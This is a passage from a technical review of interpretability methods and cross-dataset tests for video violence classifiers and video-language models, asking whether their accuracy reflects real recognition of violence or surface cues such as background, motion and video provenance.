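Tests with hard negatives and swapped backgrounds show how a classifier's output changes with the clip. Researchers can also examine the network's internal features to see whether any of them track violence, and whether the output depends on those or on other features. This could reveal a cue that nobody thought to test for. Apart from heat maps, little of this work seems to have been done on violence classifiers, so most of the relevant results come from networks trained for other tasks.

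### Heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of a frame that contributed most to the output. The usual method is Grad-CAM, which *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) applies to videos of guns. A late layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and the grid Aₖ holds the strength of feature k at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score y would change with a small change at each position, and averages this over the grid to get a weight for the feature:

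αₖ = average over positions of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

A map centred on the fighters doesn't reveal which features the network used, because of the sum in the second line. Features for a swinging arm, two large figures and a dark jacket may all be active at the same place. The map adds them together, so it can show the same bright patch whichever has the largest weight.

Senadeera and colleagues show heat maps from FuseMamba-VD for a violent clip that it classified correctly. The map from the half of the network that handles spatial detail highlights a partly hidden fight, while the map from the half that handles movement highlights several places and frames. They conclude that the model focuses accurately on human interaction. But their system first crops each frame to the people it detects, which removes much of the background the maps could have highlighted. A network that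 measured only how close together people stood would probably produce a similar map.

Heat maps are more informative when they highlight something unexpected. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (2024), Saha, Gupta and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer that had classified clips as "playing tennis". One map highlights the moving rackets, while another highlights the court but not the players. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of the method, includes a cricket video whose map highlights the scoreboard. If a violence classifier's map highlighted a watermark, that would be a good reason to suspect a shortcut.

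A model may still rely on a surface cue that a map doesn't highlight. For the same cricket video, the ordinary Grad-CAM map didn't single out the scoreboard, so whether a map shows a cue can depend on the method. Saha and colleagues also cite research in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks.

Blurring a region of the picture tests more directly whether that region matters. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the effect of blurring a chosen patch with that of blurring a random one. In a violent clip, though, blurring the fighters would obscure their movements, faces and clothes at once.

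### Linear probes

A linear probe can test whether a network's features contain a particular kind of information. It calculates w·h + b from a clip's features h, and training adjusts the weights w so that violent clips score higher, while the network stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new clips, the features contain something that separates the classes, but it could be a surface cue.

Work on language models shows that a good probe score can be misleading. Maruyama and Pace looked for directions that represent harmfulness in 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during training. For each of seven kinds of harm, they averaged the model's internal features over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then used the difference between the averages as a probe. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

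The probes had AUCs of about 0.9 or more even on the earliest versions of the model, including one near random initialisation, which could hardly have learned what harm is. Maruyama and Pace suspected that the probes were identifying harmful prompts by certain words. When they had another model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early AUCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUCs on the reworded prompts rose as training progressed and were high in the finished model, so the model does seem to have learned something that doesn't depend on the exact words. The original test couldn't show this because its AUCs were high throughout training.

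They then tried harmful prompts from other datasets, paired with harmless versions that kept the original sentence structure. The AUC near initialisation was only 0.5 to 0.7. When they also paraphrased the harmless versions, the early AUC rose again, probably because the two classes now differed in style. Violence datasets can have the same problem when the non-violent clips come from a different source than the fights, because a probe can easily separate the classes by source. Non-violent clips from the same videos as the fights are like the prompts with matched sentence structure.

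The same control would work for video. If a probe could pick out the fights in Movies Fight using features from an untrained network, a high score after training would be weak evidence that the network had learned about violence.

Another useful test would be to train a violence probe on a network's features for RWF-2000 clips and test it on RLVS. A high AUC would rule out cues that work only in RWF-2000, but not cues that both datasets share, such as fast movement. Comparing a probe with the classifier's own output could reveal more. If a classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on bus clips, but a probe trained on its features for a third dataset reached 0.85 on the same clips, those features would contain useful information that the classifier's last layer did not use.

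A second probe could try to identify which dataset a clip came from, as Torralba and Efros did with photographs. It should use only non-violent clips, so that differences in the amount of violence can't help. High accuracy would show that the features contain provenance cues, but not that these affect the violence score. To check that, let δ be the difference between the average features of non-violent clips from the two datasets. If w now stands for the weights of the classifier's last layer, the average score before conversion to a probability differs by

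w·δ.

A large value means that non-violent clips from one dataset score higher than those from the other, which could produce a threshold shift. If the value is near zero, the average score is unaffected, even if the probe easily identifies the dataset.

### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors test whether a model's output is sensitive to a concept that the researcher has chosen, such as camera shake. The researcher collects clips that show the concept and random clips that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate their features. Its weights give a direction v, the concept vector. The next step is to calculate how the class score y would respond to a small change in that direction:

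sensitivity = v · ∂y/∂h.

The share of clips with a positive sensitivity measures the concept's influence on the class.

Saha and colleagues adapted this method to video and tested it on "playing tennis" in three layers of a Video Swin Transformer. They made concept clips of a person playing, a racket and a ball, using either one repeated image or a moving crop that followed the object. In the last layer, the moving versions had much more influence than the still ones, which suggests that the network used movement. But the method tests only the concepts that researchers choose, so it can easily miss an important cue. For example, they didn't test the court, although one of their heat maps had highlighted it.

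Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's features from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + constant, with most zⱼ equal to zero.

Researchers then look at the images or clips where a particular zⱼ is highest and try to work out what these inputs have in common. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) used this method on videos of people handling objects. One feature responded to flat surfaces whatever the person was doing, and another responded to someone pushing an object off a table. If a violence classifier had similarly separate features for the place and the action, researchers could test how much its output depended on each.

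However, the features can be unstable. A standard sparse autoencoder selects the active features separately for each patch of each frame, so a feature for a pushing hand may disappear for a frame. The correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames averaged 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original network's features. Training the autoencoder to keep its features consistent over time reduced this instability.

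Descriptions of features are also often uncertain. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) examined the ten features that rose most around the moment when an object changed state, for example by changing shape. Five clips were reviewed for each feature. Five of the features had a recurring visual pattern, such as a hand applying force to an object, and the other five were ambiguous. Five clips are too few to rule out that a feature for "applying force" also responds to something unrelated.

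In *BlueGlass* (2025), Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl found a feature for hands in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in pictures. The feature was often active when the model predicted a knife or a phone, even in pictures where the object was absent or unclear. They suggest that the model sometimes uses hands as a shortcut for detecting the things people hold. A violence classifier with the same shortcut might mistake an empty hand for an armed one. But this result is a correlation, which doesn't establish that the feature caused the predictions.

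### Deleting an internal feature

Changing the feature and measuring the output is a stronger test. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 in the last layer's features, and the classifier's score is w·h + b. Deleting the direction replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which changes the score by

−(h·v)(w·v).

If w·v is zero, the deletion does not change the score, even if a probe along v identifies every violent clip correctly. A high probe score shows that the information is present, while the deletion tests whether the output uses it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same distinction with a toy model, where an intervention is needed to establish what an autoencoder's directions do, even if they match the true features perfectly.

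Interventions have exposed shortcuts in networks that classify photographs. In ImageNet, freight cars are often covered in graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces one network's "freight car" prediction back to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers took seven classes with known false cues, including freight cars, and deleted the suspect feature for each. The network became better at separating pictures of the real object from pictures with only the cue, with average AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). So the network had relied on these features but didn't need them to classify ordinary pictures.

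Background cues can be harder to remove. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that pair land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. They deleted features that were more active with a particular background. Even in the best layer, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when they accepted slightly lower accuracy on the other combinations.

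CLIP may have represented the background in many other features that Joseph and colleagues didn't delete, or those pictures may be difficult for other reasons too. A small effect from deleting one set of features therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the background. Even when the researchers amplified features in the deeper layers, only about 10% to 15% of them had a strong and fairly specific effect on the output.

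For video, Dokme and Vishwanath deleted the ten features that mattered most to a probe for actions. Its accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%, while deleting ten random features made no real difference. But deleting the top 100 lowered accuracy less, to 16.1%. They attribute such reversals to interactions between features that count for and against an action. The size of a drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a feature.

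### Hiding the dataset from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which Ciampi and colleagues used in their 2024 tests on buses and hockey, is a coarser intervention that changes the features during training. The network has one output that classifies source clips as violent or not and another that predicts whether a clip comes from the source or the target dataset. Training improves the second output as usual but reverses its gradient before adjusting the shared features, so the features change in ways that make the datasets harder to tell apart.

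They also tried minimum class confusion (MCC), which penalises uncertainty between the two classes in the classifier's predictions for the unlabelled target clips, rather than making the datasets look alike. Roughly, it pushes each clip's probability away from 0.5.

These are the results for the most accurate network on each target dataset, in both cases a frame-by-frame one:

| Network and target | Trained on | No adaptation | DANN | MCC |
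|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Bus Violence | Surveillance Camera Fight | 55%, AUC 0.60 | 57%, AUC 0.61 | 60%, AUC 0.68 |
| ResNet50, Bus Violence | RWF-2000 | 56%, AUC 0.63 | 58%, AUC 0.66 | 61%, AUC 0.67 |
| ResNet50, Bus Violence | RLVS | 55%, AUC 0.58 | 57%, AUC 0.61 | 63%, AUC 0.64 |
| VGG16, Hockey Fight | Surveillance Camera Fight | 69%, AUC 0.80 | 71%, AUC 0.82 | 73%, AUC 0.84 |
| VGG16, Hockey Fight | RWF-2000 | 77%, AUC 0.89 | 79%, AUC 0.90 | 81%, AUC 0.91 |
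| VGG16, Hockey Fight | RLVS | 82%, AUC 0.89 | 82%, AUC 0.91 | 85%, AUC 0.92 |

Ciampi and colleagues describe the eight-point improvement from 55% to 63% as a gain of about 14%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. With three runs and a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. DANN's two-point gain from RLVS to buses could therefore be due to chance, though similar gains in four other rows suggest a small real effect. MCC's eight-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

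DANN might have been expected to help more if features peculiar to the source dataset were the main problem. But it may have failed to hide which dataset a video came from, since the reported results don't show how well the second output could still identify the dataset after training.

Hiding the dataset completely might not help either. Suppose a single feature is +1 for violent source clips and −1 for the rest, with the signs reversed in the target dataset. If half the clips in each dataset are violent, both have equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so the feature can't be used to tell which dataset a clip came from. A classifier that learned its rule from the source would still get every target clip wrong, and DANN has no target labels to correct it. DANN's training also does not specifically remove cues that work in both datasets, such as people standing close together.

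A large gain from DANN wouldn't prove that the original classifier had relied on surface cues, because it could also come from better recognition of blurred or badly lit fights.

MCC's larger gains are just as ambiguous, because MCC could strengthen either a weak response to fighting itself or a reliance on surface cues. For example, if a network already gave slightly higher scores to clips of bus passengers close together, MCC could push those clips towards violent and the others towards non-violent. Accuracy would then rise on Bus Violence, where fights and robberies bring people together, even if the network had learned nothing more about violence.

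## Video-language models with broad pretraining

Ciampi and colleagues trained a network on 300 surveillance clips and tested it on footage from a bus, so they could ask what those clips had taught it beyond its pretraining on Kinetics. That question hardly applies to a video-language model. Its pretraining included a vast number of videos and captions, many of them presumably with words like "fight" and "violence", so it can answer questions about violence before it processes any clip from a violence dataset. Its score on a new dataset mostly reflects how well it applies a word it already saw in pretraining.

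A model that has never had a dataset's labels can't have learned some of its shortcuts, such as a watermark that happens to appear on the fights. It could still use associations that hold across captioned video in general. For example, videos that people describe as fights probably often show crowds, night streets and shaky cameras.

### Passengers in real and generated cars

In *Generalized VLM-Based In-Car Violence Detection Leveraging Synthetic Data*, Zeidan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional classifier with a video-language model on MoLa, a dataset of 1,280 videos of passengers in a car. The passengers perform 12 violent scenarios and 8 harmless ones. The violent videos usually begin peacefully, so the researchers split each one into two clips at the point where the violence starts. The same people and seats therefore appear in both classes. No one in the test clips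 appears in the training clips.

The conventional classifier was a Temporal Shift Module (TSM), an image network that passes some of its features between neighbouring frames, pretrained on Kinetics. The video-language model was InternVideo2-Chat, which has about 8.3 billion weights. Zeidan and colleagues froze the video encoder and trained only 48 million weights. These were in the layer that connects the video features to the language model and in the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to a frozen network.

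For new footage, they used Wan2.2, a model that generates video from text, to make 673 four-second clips of passengers in cars, 332 of them violent. They reviewed every clip by hand and rejected distorted or ambiguous ones. These are the results, with error rates worked out from the paper's other figures:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
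| TSM | MoLa | MoLa | 98.5% | 1% | 2% |
| InternVideo2-Chat | MoLa | MoLa | 98.7% | 2% | 1% |
| TSM | MoLa | Generated clips | 52.7% | 96% | 0% |
| InternVideo2-Chat | MoLa | Generated clips | 91.1% | 1% | 17% |
| InternVideo2-Chat | No violence clips | MoLa | 79.3% | 48% | 5% |
| InternVideo2-Chat | Generated clips | MoLa | 90.5% | 20% | 4% |

Zeidan and colleagues conclude that the video-language model generalises better. They suggest that matching video with language may help a model capture the meaning of violence instead of relying on motion patterns.

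TSM's failure may be less complete than its accuracy suggests. Among the generated clips, it flagged only 14 of the 332 violent ones (4.2% recall) and none of the 341 harmless ones (100% precision). If its scores were unrelated to violence, all 14 flagged clips would be violent only about once in 20,000 times. The scores therefore contained some information about violence, and a threshold shift could explain many of the misses. If the scores are normally distributed, as the earlier estimates assumed, the lack of false alarms would put the AUC at roughly 0.68 or more. Zeidan and colleagues give no AUC for either model, so the accuracy gap between 52.7% and 91.1% doesn't show how much better the language model ranks the clips.

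MoLa's violent clips last about 7 seconds on average and its harmless ones about 12. InternVideo2-Chat received 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, so the frames were about 0.44 seconds apart in a 7-second clip and 0.75 seconds apart in a 12-second one. A model could use that difference to score well on MoLa. The generated clips all last four seconds, so frame spacing can't help there. The 91.1% on the generated clips is therefore better evidence than the 98.7% on MoLa that InternVideo2-Chat responded to what the passengers did.

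The shorter clips could have caused TSM to miss violence. If its frames were also evenly spaced, they were closer together in time in the generated clips, so people moved less between frames. A model that relied on this movement would flag fewer clips, even if the punches were equally fast. Zeidan and colleagues mention TSM's dependence on motion and the short duration of the generated violence as possible causes, and note that Wan2.2 produced subtler violence than the real clips show. Cutting the MoLa test clips to four seconds would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

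The generated clips differ from MoLa more in how the footage looks than in what people do. Their 29 actions are based on MoLa's, so a model trained on real punches in a car was tested on generated punches in a car. InternVideo2-Chat evidently didn't depend on one car or on the people in MoLa, which is a success, but a general concept of violence should also cover acts absent from training. The generated clips may also contain a surface cue, because the example prompt in the paper describes an angry face for the attacker and a shocked one for the victim. If the harmless prompts described relaxed faces, expressions alone could distinguish many of the violent clips from the harmless ones.

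Pretraining on captions, which video generators also learn from, doesn't always make artificial video easy for a model to classify. *RoMod* (2026) reports that three models not trained for the task detected unusual events fairly well in XD-Violence and UCF-Crime, but reached an AUC of only 57% to 59% on UBnormal, a synthetic benchmark with less realistic images.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language either. InternVideo2-Chat is far larger than TSM and was pretrained much more broadly, so it might have done as well with an ordinary classification layer in place of the language model. Zeidan and colleagues also don't report how InternVideo2-Chat did on the generated clips before any training on MoLa. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether training on MoLa contributed to the 91.1%.

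### A general concept of violence?

InternVideo2-Chat caught 51.9% of the violent clips in MoLa when tested zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. Zeidan and colleagues write that the model "understands the general concept of violence" but struggles with subtle interactions inside a vehicle.

About 37% of the test clips are violent, so answering "no" every time would be about 63% accurate. The model's 79.3% is clearly better, and recognising the car or the passengers can't explain it, since these are the same in both classes. But a model that flagged only the most vigorous movement would also have few false alarms and many misses. Sorting the misses by scenario could help show whether the model recognised violence or only vigorous movement. If it missed threats with a weapon but caught every struggle, its answers probably depended on movement.

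Training on MoLa reduced the miss rate from 48% to 2%, even though the video encoder stayed frozen. The encoder's features must therefore have already contained enough information to separate the two classes, and the language model hadn't made full use of it. That information could be about violence or something else that differs between the classes, such as clip length.

Training on the generated clips alone reduced both misses and false alarms on MoLa. Lowering the threshold could not have reduced both, so the model had become better at distinguishing violent clips from non-violent ones. Neither this result nor the zero-shot one is strictly a cross-dataset result, because Zeidan and colleagues used labelled MoLa clips to choose the best prompt and version of the trained model.

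### Zero-shot results on older datasets

For *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection*, researchers gave several video-language models clips from RLVS and RWF-2000 and asked whether each showed a fight scene. The two figures marked "about" follow from the models' accuracy on both datasets together:

| Model | RLVS | RWF-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 95.8% | about 89% |
| LLaVA-7B | 94.2% | 86.8% |
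| InternVL3 | 92.8% | about 84% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 91.0% | 85.8% |
| MiniCPM | 87.8% | not reported |
| Ovis2-4B | 60.8% | not reported |

Four of these models were more accurate on RWF-2000 than the small networks that Coşkun and colleagues had trained on it, which scored 78.5% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that a model can do well on these datasets without relying on cues peculiar to them.

The paper attributes the lower scores on RWF-2000 to domain shift, which is an odd explanation for models trained on neither dataset. RWF-2000 may just be harder, since its fights are often distant and the setting probably provides fewer clues than in RLVS. A single score can also be hard to interpret. Ovis2-4B is a smaller version of the best model and was asked the same question, so its 60.8% could reflect a tendency to favour one answer as much as a failure to recognise fights.

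Other researchers got much lower scores from the same two datasets. Ditchfield-Ogle and Mitkov (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and Multimodal Language Models*, used two language models that judged frames one at a time, Llama 3.2 Vision and Janus Pro. For comparison, they trained a video transformer, TimeSformer, and a random forest on RLVS. The random forest received only nine statistics about the amount of motion:

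| Model | Trained on RLVS | RLVS | RWF-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | Yes | 96.4% | 68.8% |
| Random forest | Yes | 78.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | No | 78.2% | 64.8% |
| Janus Pro | No | 74.4% | 74.7% |

The last two results for RWF-2000 may be swapped. They match the paper's table of scores, but its confusion matrices show 74.7% for Llama and 64.8% for Janus Pro. Either way, one language model kept most of its accuracy and the other lost roughly 10 points or more, so a model without violence training doesn't always do equally well on both datasets.

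Llama and Janus Pro missed almost no violence in RLVS but flagged 45% and 54% of the harmless clips, including cricket games. This may be partly because the models judged single frames. Ditchfield-Ogle and Mitkov don't explain how they combined the results, but if one flagged frame out of 16 was enough to flag a clip, a model that wrongly flagged each frame with an independent 5% probability would flag 56% of harmless clips.

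The random forest used only the amount of motion and was about as accurate as Llama on RLVS. Motion is evidently a useful cue in RLVS, but what the forest learned there helped little on RWF-2000.

Results on UCF-Crime look weaker still. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (Thuau, Haidar and Chelouah, 2025) tested three models on classifying footage as normal or as one of 13 kinds of incident. Ovis2-8B was 65.3% accurate, Qwen-VL 51.3% and LLaVA 47.8%. Half the videos in UCF-Crime are normal, so labelling every video "normal" would be 50% accurate.

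Thuau and colleagues then merged similar classes, such as assault and fighting, and dropped three others. Accuracy for Ovis2-8B rose to 81.0%. Merging assault with fighting makes sense if the question is whether a video contains any violence. But one of the dropped classes was abuse, which they removed because its examples are subtle and ambiguous. A rule based on vigorous movement would probably do worst on those videos.

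### Violent video with a human reference

The best zero-shot result comes from *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, November 2026), which tested several systems on 799 clips from XD-Violence without training any of them on violence labels. A single model that received pictures and sound had an AUC of 0.997 and an F1 of 0.968. F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1.

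A second system did almost as well. Separate models described what happened in every four seconds of video, listed the objects they detected, transcribed speech, and noted sounds such as gunshots or screams. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, then classified the video from this text alone, with an AUC of 0.992 and an F1 of 0.967.

This result is useful evidence about surface cues because the text descriptions leave most of them out. The instruction was to describe what people do and what happens, so compression and camera shake would reach the language model only if a description happened to mention them. Near-perfect scores on XD-Violence evidently don't require such cues. Descriptions sometimes mention a dark corridor or smoke, so the setting could still contribute to the scores.

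Mokhtari and colleagues also tested whether the language model's decisions depended on the observations it cited. When they hid those observations, 49% of its decisions changed, compared with 0.6% when they hid the same number of other observations, chosen at random. This suggests that the model used what it cited, though they don't separate observations about acts from those about places.

Ganesh's tests are another reason to think source cues can't explain everything. Footage from before the violence gave an AUC of about 0.83 on part of XD-Violence, far below 0.997. But a stronger model that also uses sound might extract more from the same footage, and nobody has repeated the test with one.

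Two people checked the labels by watching samples of the clips and deciding whether a security operator would need to look at them. Of the clips each person could decide, one agreed with the labels on 98% and the other on all of them. They gave the same answer on 29 of the 30 clips that both watched. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be a problem, but the high agreement also shows that the test clips are clear-cut. Most come from films and online videos, and only eight of the 799 show abuse as their main class. Filmmakers usually frame and light violence so that viewers can follow it. A score of 0.997 on such clips is weak evidence of how well a model would classify play-fighting or a scuffle in the corner of a dark street.

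### Police body cameras

Police body-camera footage is much less orderly. *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) reports that models fail to identify basic details in about one case in four. The tests used 185 hours of video from American police departments, in which students marked when an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. On one-minute clips, the best of 12 models was about 77% accurate and the worst 11%. The paper behind the article, *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds that even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble identifying drawn weapons.

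Princeton Engineering reports that the researchers blame training on video that is staged, well lit and clear. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether a model misunderstood an action or couldn't make it out, since a gun can be a few dark pixels in shaky footage. The test also covers particular police actions rather than violence in general, and the models named in the article date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

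*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested newer systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 British recordings. The systems had to find events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser and say when they occurred. The best F1 was 63.1 out of 100. An event counted only if both its type and its timing roughly matched, so the score reflects recognition and timing together and can't be compared with the 0.968 on XD-Violence.

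Mustafa and Husain also counted events that a system reported but the recording didn't support. These made up 13.6% of the total for their own system, which used GPT-5 to classify the events. Shortcut learning might explain some of them, since a model that had learned what usually happens in police videos could report a handcuffing because the scene is typical of one. The study doesn't establish why the unsupported events occurred.

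### The prompt as a definition

A small classifier takes its definition of violence from its training labels. For a zero-shot model, the wording of the question does much of that work. Here is how three of the questions would apply to some doubtful cases if one took them literally:

| Question, in short | Body check in hockey | Pointing a gun | Car accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a fight scene? (*Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection*) | No | Probably not | No |
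| Is there harm, a threat, forceful contact or aggression with a weapon? (Zeidan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Does violence or danger, accidents included, need an operator's attention? (Mokhtari and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

A model could follow the second question perfectly and still do badly on Hockey Fight, where ordinary play counts as non-violent. More detailed definitions don't always solve this. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) uses a prompt for UCF-Crime that gives wrestling as an example of fighting and defines normal footage as routine and non-violent, so a friendly wrestling match could fit either category.

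The wording of the prompt can greatly change the results. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could find anomalous behaviour in surveillance clips from the ShanghaiTech dataset. With one prompt, the model had a precision of 100% and a recall of 4.5% on three-second clips. When the prompt also listed the events that the dataset's makers had counted as anomalies, such as fighting and theft, recall rose to 53.3%, precision fell to 81.2%, and F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.64.

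The first pair of figures is almost the same as TSM's on the generated cars. The low recall here didn't mean that the model couldn't detect the events, since adding a single sentence led it to report many of them. Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The list may have changed what the model counted as anomalous or made it more likely to answer yes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

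Prompts with the same meaning can also give different results. A longer version of the same request, with the same list of events, had an F1 of only 0.16. When Mokhtari and colleagues reworded their instructions, however, their results changed by at most 0.003. But they left the question unchanged, so they didn't test a different definition. Changing a definition in another part of their system had a large effect. A language model marked 715 lines of speech as threats when the definition included orders at gunpoint and verbal attacks, and many of those lines were ordinary commands in films. Restricting the definition to threats of violence reduced the number to 129.

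Choosing the prompt that does best on labelled clips, as Zeidan and colleagues did, fits the definition of violence to the dataset. This is a much weaker form of training than adjusting millions of weights, but it still uses the labels. However, a prompt also makes it easier to check whether the definition caused a failure. If a model missed thefts on Bus Violence and then caught them when the question mentioned theft, the original definition would have caused the misses.

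### Test clips in the pretraining data

RLVS, RWF-2000, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence have all been public for years, so a video-language model's pretraining data may include their clips. If a developer collected the videos with their file names, the data would also include the labels for XD-Violence and RLVS, because the names contain them. Mokhtari and colleagues hid the XD-Violence file names from their annotators for this reason, and Ditchfield-Ogle and Mitkov read the RLVS labels from the file names.

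Small amounts of overlap wouldn't matter much. Suppose a model remembers the labels for a share c of the test clips and is right on a share g of the rest, so that

accuracy = c + (1 − c)·g.

If Ovis2-8B were only 85% accurate on unfamiliar clips, it would need to have memorized 72% of RLVS to score 95.8% on it. That could happen if its training data included a copy of the whole dataset, but not if it included only a few stray clips.

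The generated car clips largely avoid this problem because Zeidan and colleagues made them after InternVideo2, which dates from 2024. This is probably the greatest strength of their experiment. But Mustafa and Husain warn that pretraining may have included both the British police recordings and news reports about the incidents, so even the models' modest scores could be too high. Filming new clips after a model's pretraining has ended is the surest way to rule out memorization.

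### Places and typical scenes

Broad pretraining doesn't remove background bias. When Zhou and colleagues swapped backgrounds, CLIP, the image network that LLaVA uses to process frames, relied more on the background than on the person. The smaller InternVL3 model did too, but to a lesser degree. LLaVA and InternVL3 were still both more than 92% accurate on RLVS, perhaps because relying on the background would often help there, since the dataset's everyday activities tend to happen in different places from its fights.

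Recognizing the setting would help much less on RWF-2000, whose violent and non-violent clips probably share many settings. LLaVA's score of 86.8% there suggests that it also responds to what people are doing. But it may be responding only to fast movement and close contact, which would identify many of the same fights. None of these zero-shot studies used a test set built around hugs, dancing or shadow-boxing. Such a test seems worthwhile, because Llama and Janus Pro flagged cricket games as violent.

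## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers have already used most of the necessary controls, but on different models and datasets. An ordinary laboratory could combine them in one study, starting with the small networks of Coşkun and colleagues, who have released their code. After training on RWF-2000, those networks had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.875 on RLVS. They may have learned to recognise fights, or the same surface cues may predict the label in both datasets. Because the networks never train on RLVS, the laboratory can test them on nearly all of the 2,000 clips in that dataset instead of about 300.

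### Step 1: One definition and no shared videos

The researchers relabel the target clips using one written definition of violence. For example, violence could mean using physical force against someone who hasn't agreed to it, or threatening to. A mugging would count, but a boxing match, a legal body check in hockey or a pickpocket's theft would not. Also relabelling a sample of the source clips would show how far the training labels depart from this definition.

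The definition must also state when violence starts and stops. *Cog-VADU* (2026) describes relabelling XD-Violence and UCF-Crime to include the cause, escalation and aftermath of every incident. This increased the number of anomalous frames by 22.5% and 39.1% respectively.

Two people label each clip independently, and a third settles disagreements. XD-Violence had only one round of annotation, according to *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025). Mokhtari and colleagues let their annotators answer "unsure" for cases such as ambiguous play-fighting, and showed one of them 20 clips twice to check consistency. Their annotators typically took about two minutes per clip, so two people would need about 130 hours combined to label 2,000 clips, though RLVS clips last only a few seconds and should go faster. The annotators should watch the clips at the size and frame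 rate the network receives, so that the study can leave out fights nobody could see under those conditions.

The researchers also remove videos that appear in both datasets. Senadeera and colleagues checked by hand every pair of clips whose features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (identical clips would score 1). But an automatic search can miss many matches. Rizwan, Khan and Kamran (2026), in *Is It PTSD or the Production?*, used face similarity to search for people who appeared in more than one interview video, and found only 34% of the 35 pairs that shared a name. Checking some pairs below the threshold would show how many duplicates the search misses.

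### Step 2: Baselines that use only the cues

Next, the researchers train simple models that receive a surface cue and nothing else:

| Cue | What the baseline receives |
|---|---|
| Crowd | Number of people, their size on screen and the distance between them |
| Motion | Average change between frames, corrected for camera movement |
| Camera | Estimated shift, rotation and zoom of the background |
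| Scene | Type of place, judged from frames with the people painted over |
| Provenance | Resolution, frame rate, compression, blur and duration |

Logistic regression or a set of small decision trees is enough for these baselines. *AV-FABLE* (2026), which introduces a dataset of manipulated videos, uses both to test whether file properties alone can predict the label. Each baseline learns from the source labels and then classifies the target clips, as the violence classifier does. One more baseline uses all the cues together.

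The audit by Rizwan and colleagues shows why such baselines are useful. It covered 634 public interview videos that researchers use to train detectors of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The PTSD videos are mostly veterans' testimonials, while the others are mostly celebrity interviews. Models that used the face had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96. But a model given only resolution, frame rate, duration and bitrate reached 0.986, and one given frames with the person erased reached 0.945. The face models' high AUCs are therefore not evidence that they detected signs of PTSD.

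A violence classifier's score on the target dataset is evidence that it recognises violence only if it beats every baseline there. Ditchfield-Ogle and Mitkov trained a video transformer on RLVS, and it beat their motion-only random forest on RWF-2000 by about 15 percentage points. The transformer evidently used more than the amount of motion, but it could have used another surface cue.

A classifier that matches a baseline may or may not be using the same cue. Researchers can check by adding its score to the baseline and measuring the improvement. When Rizwan and colleagues added face features to the person-free background, the AUC rose by only 0.002 on familiar sources but by 0.032 on unseen ones, so the face contained some information that the background lacked.

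### Step 3: Violent and non-violent clips with the same cues

The researchers now pair each violent target clip with the non-violent clip that has the most similar cues. A standard measure of the difference between clips i and j is Gower's distance,

d(i, j) = average over cues of |xᵢ − xⱼ| / range of that cue,

where a category such as type of place counts as 0 if it is the same and 1 if it is different. Each non-violent clip is available for one pair only, and the researchers discard pairs that are too far apart. If the matching worked, the baselines from step 2 should have AUCs near 0.5 on the remaining clips.

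Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used this method on X-rays. Their model had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images and 0.76 when the patients with and without fractures were matched by age and sex. When they also matched patients by weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, reduced it to 0.52, no better than guessing. They conclude that the model had been predicting fractures from these variables rather than detecting the fractures in the images.

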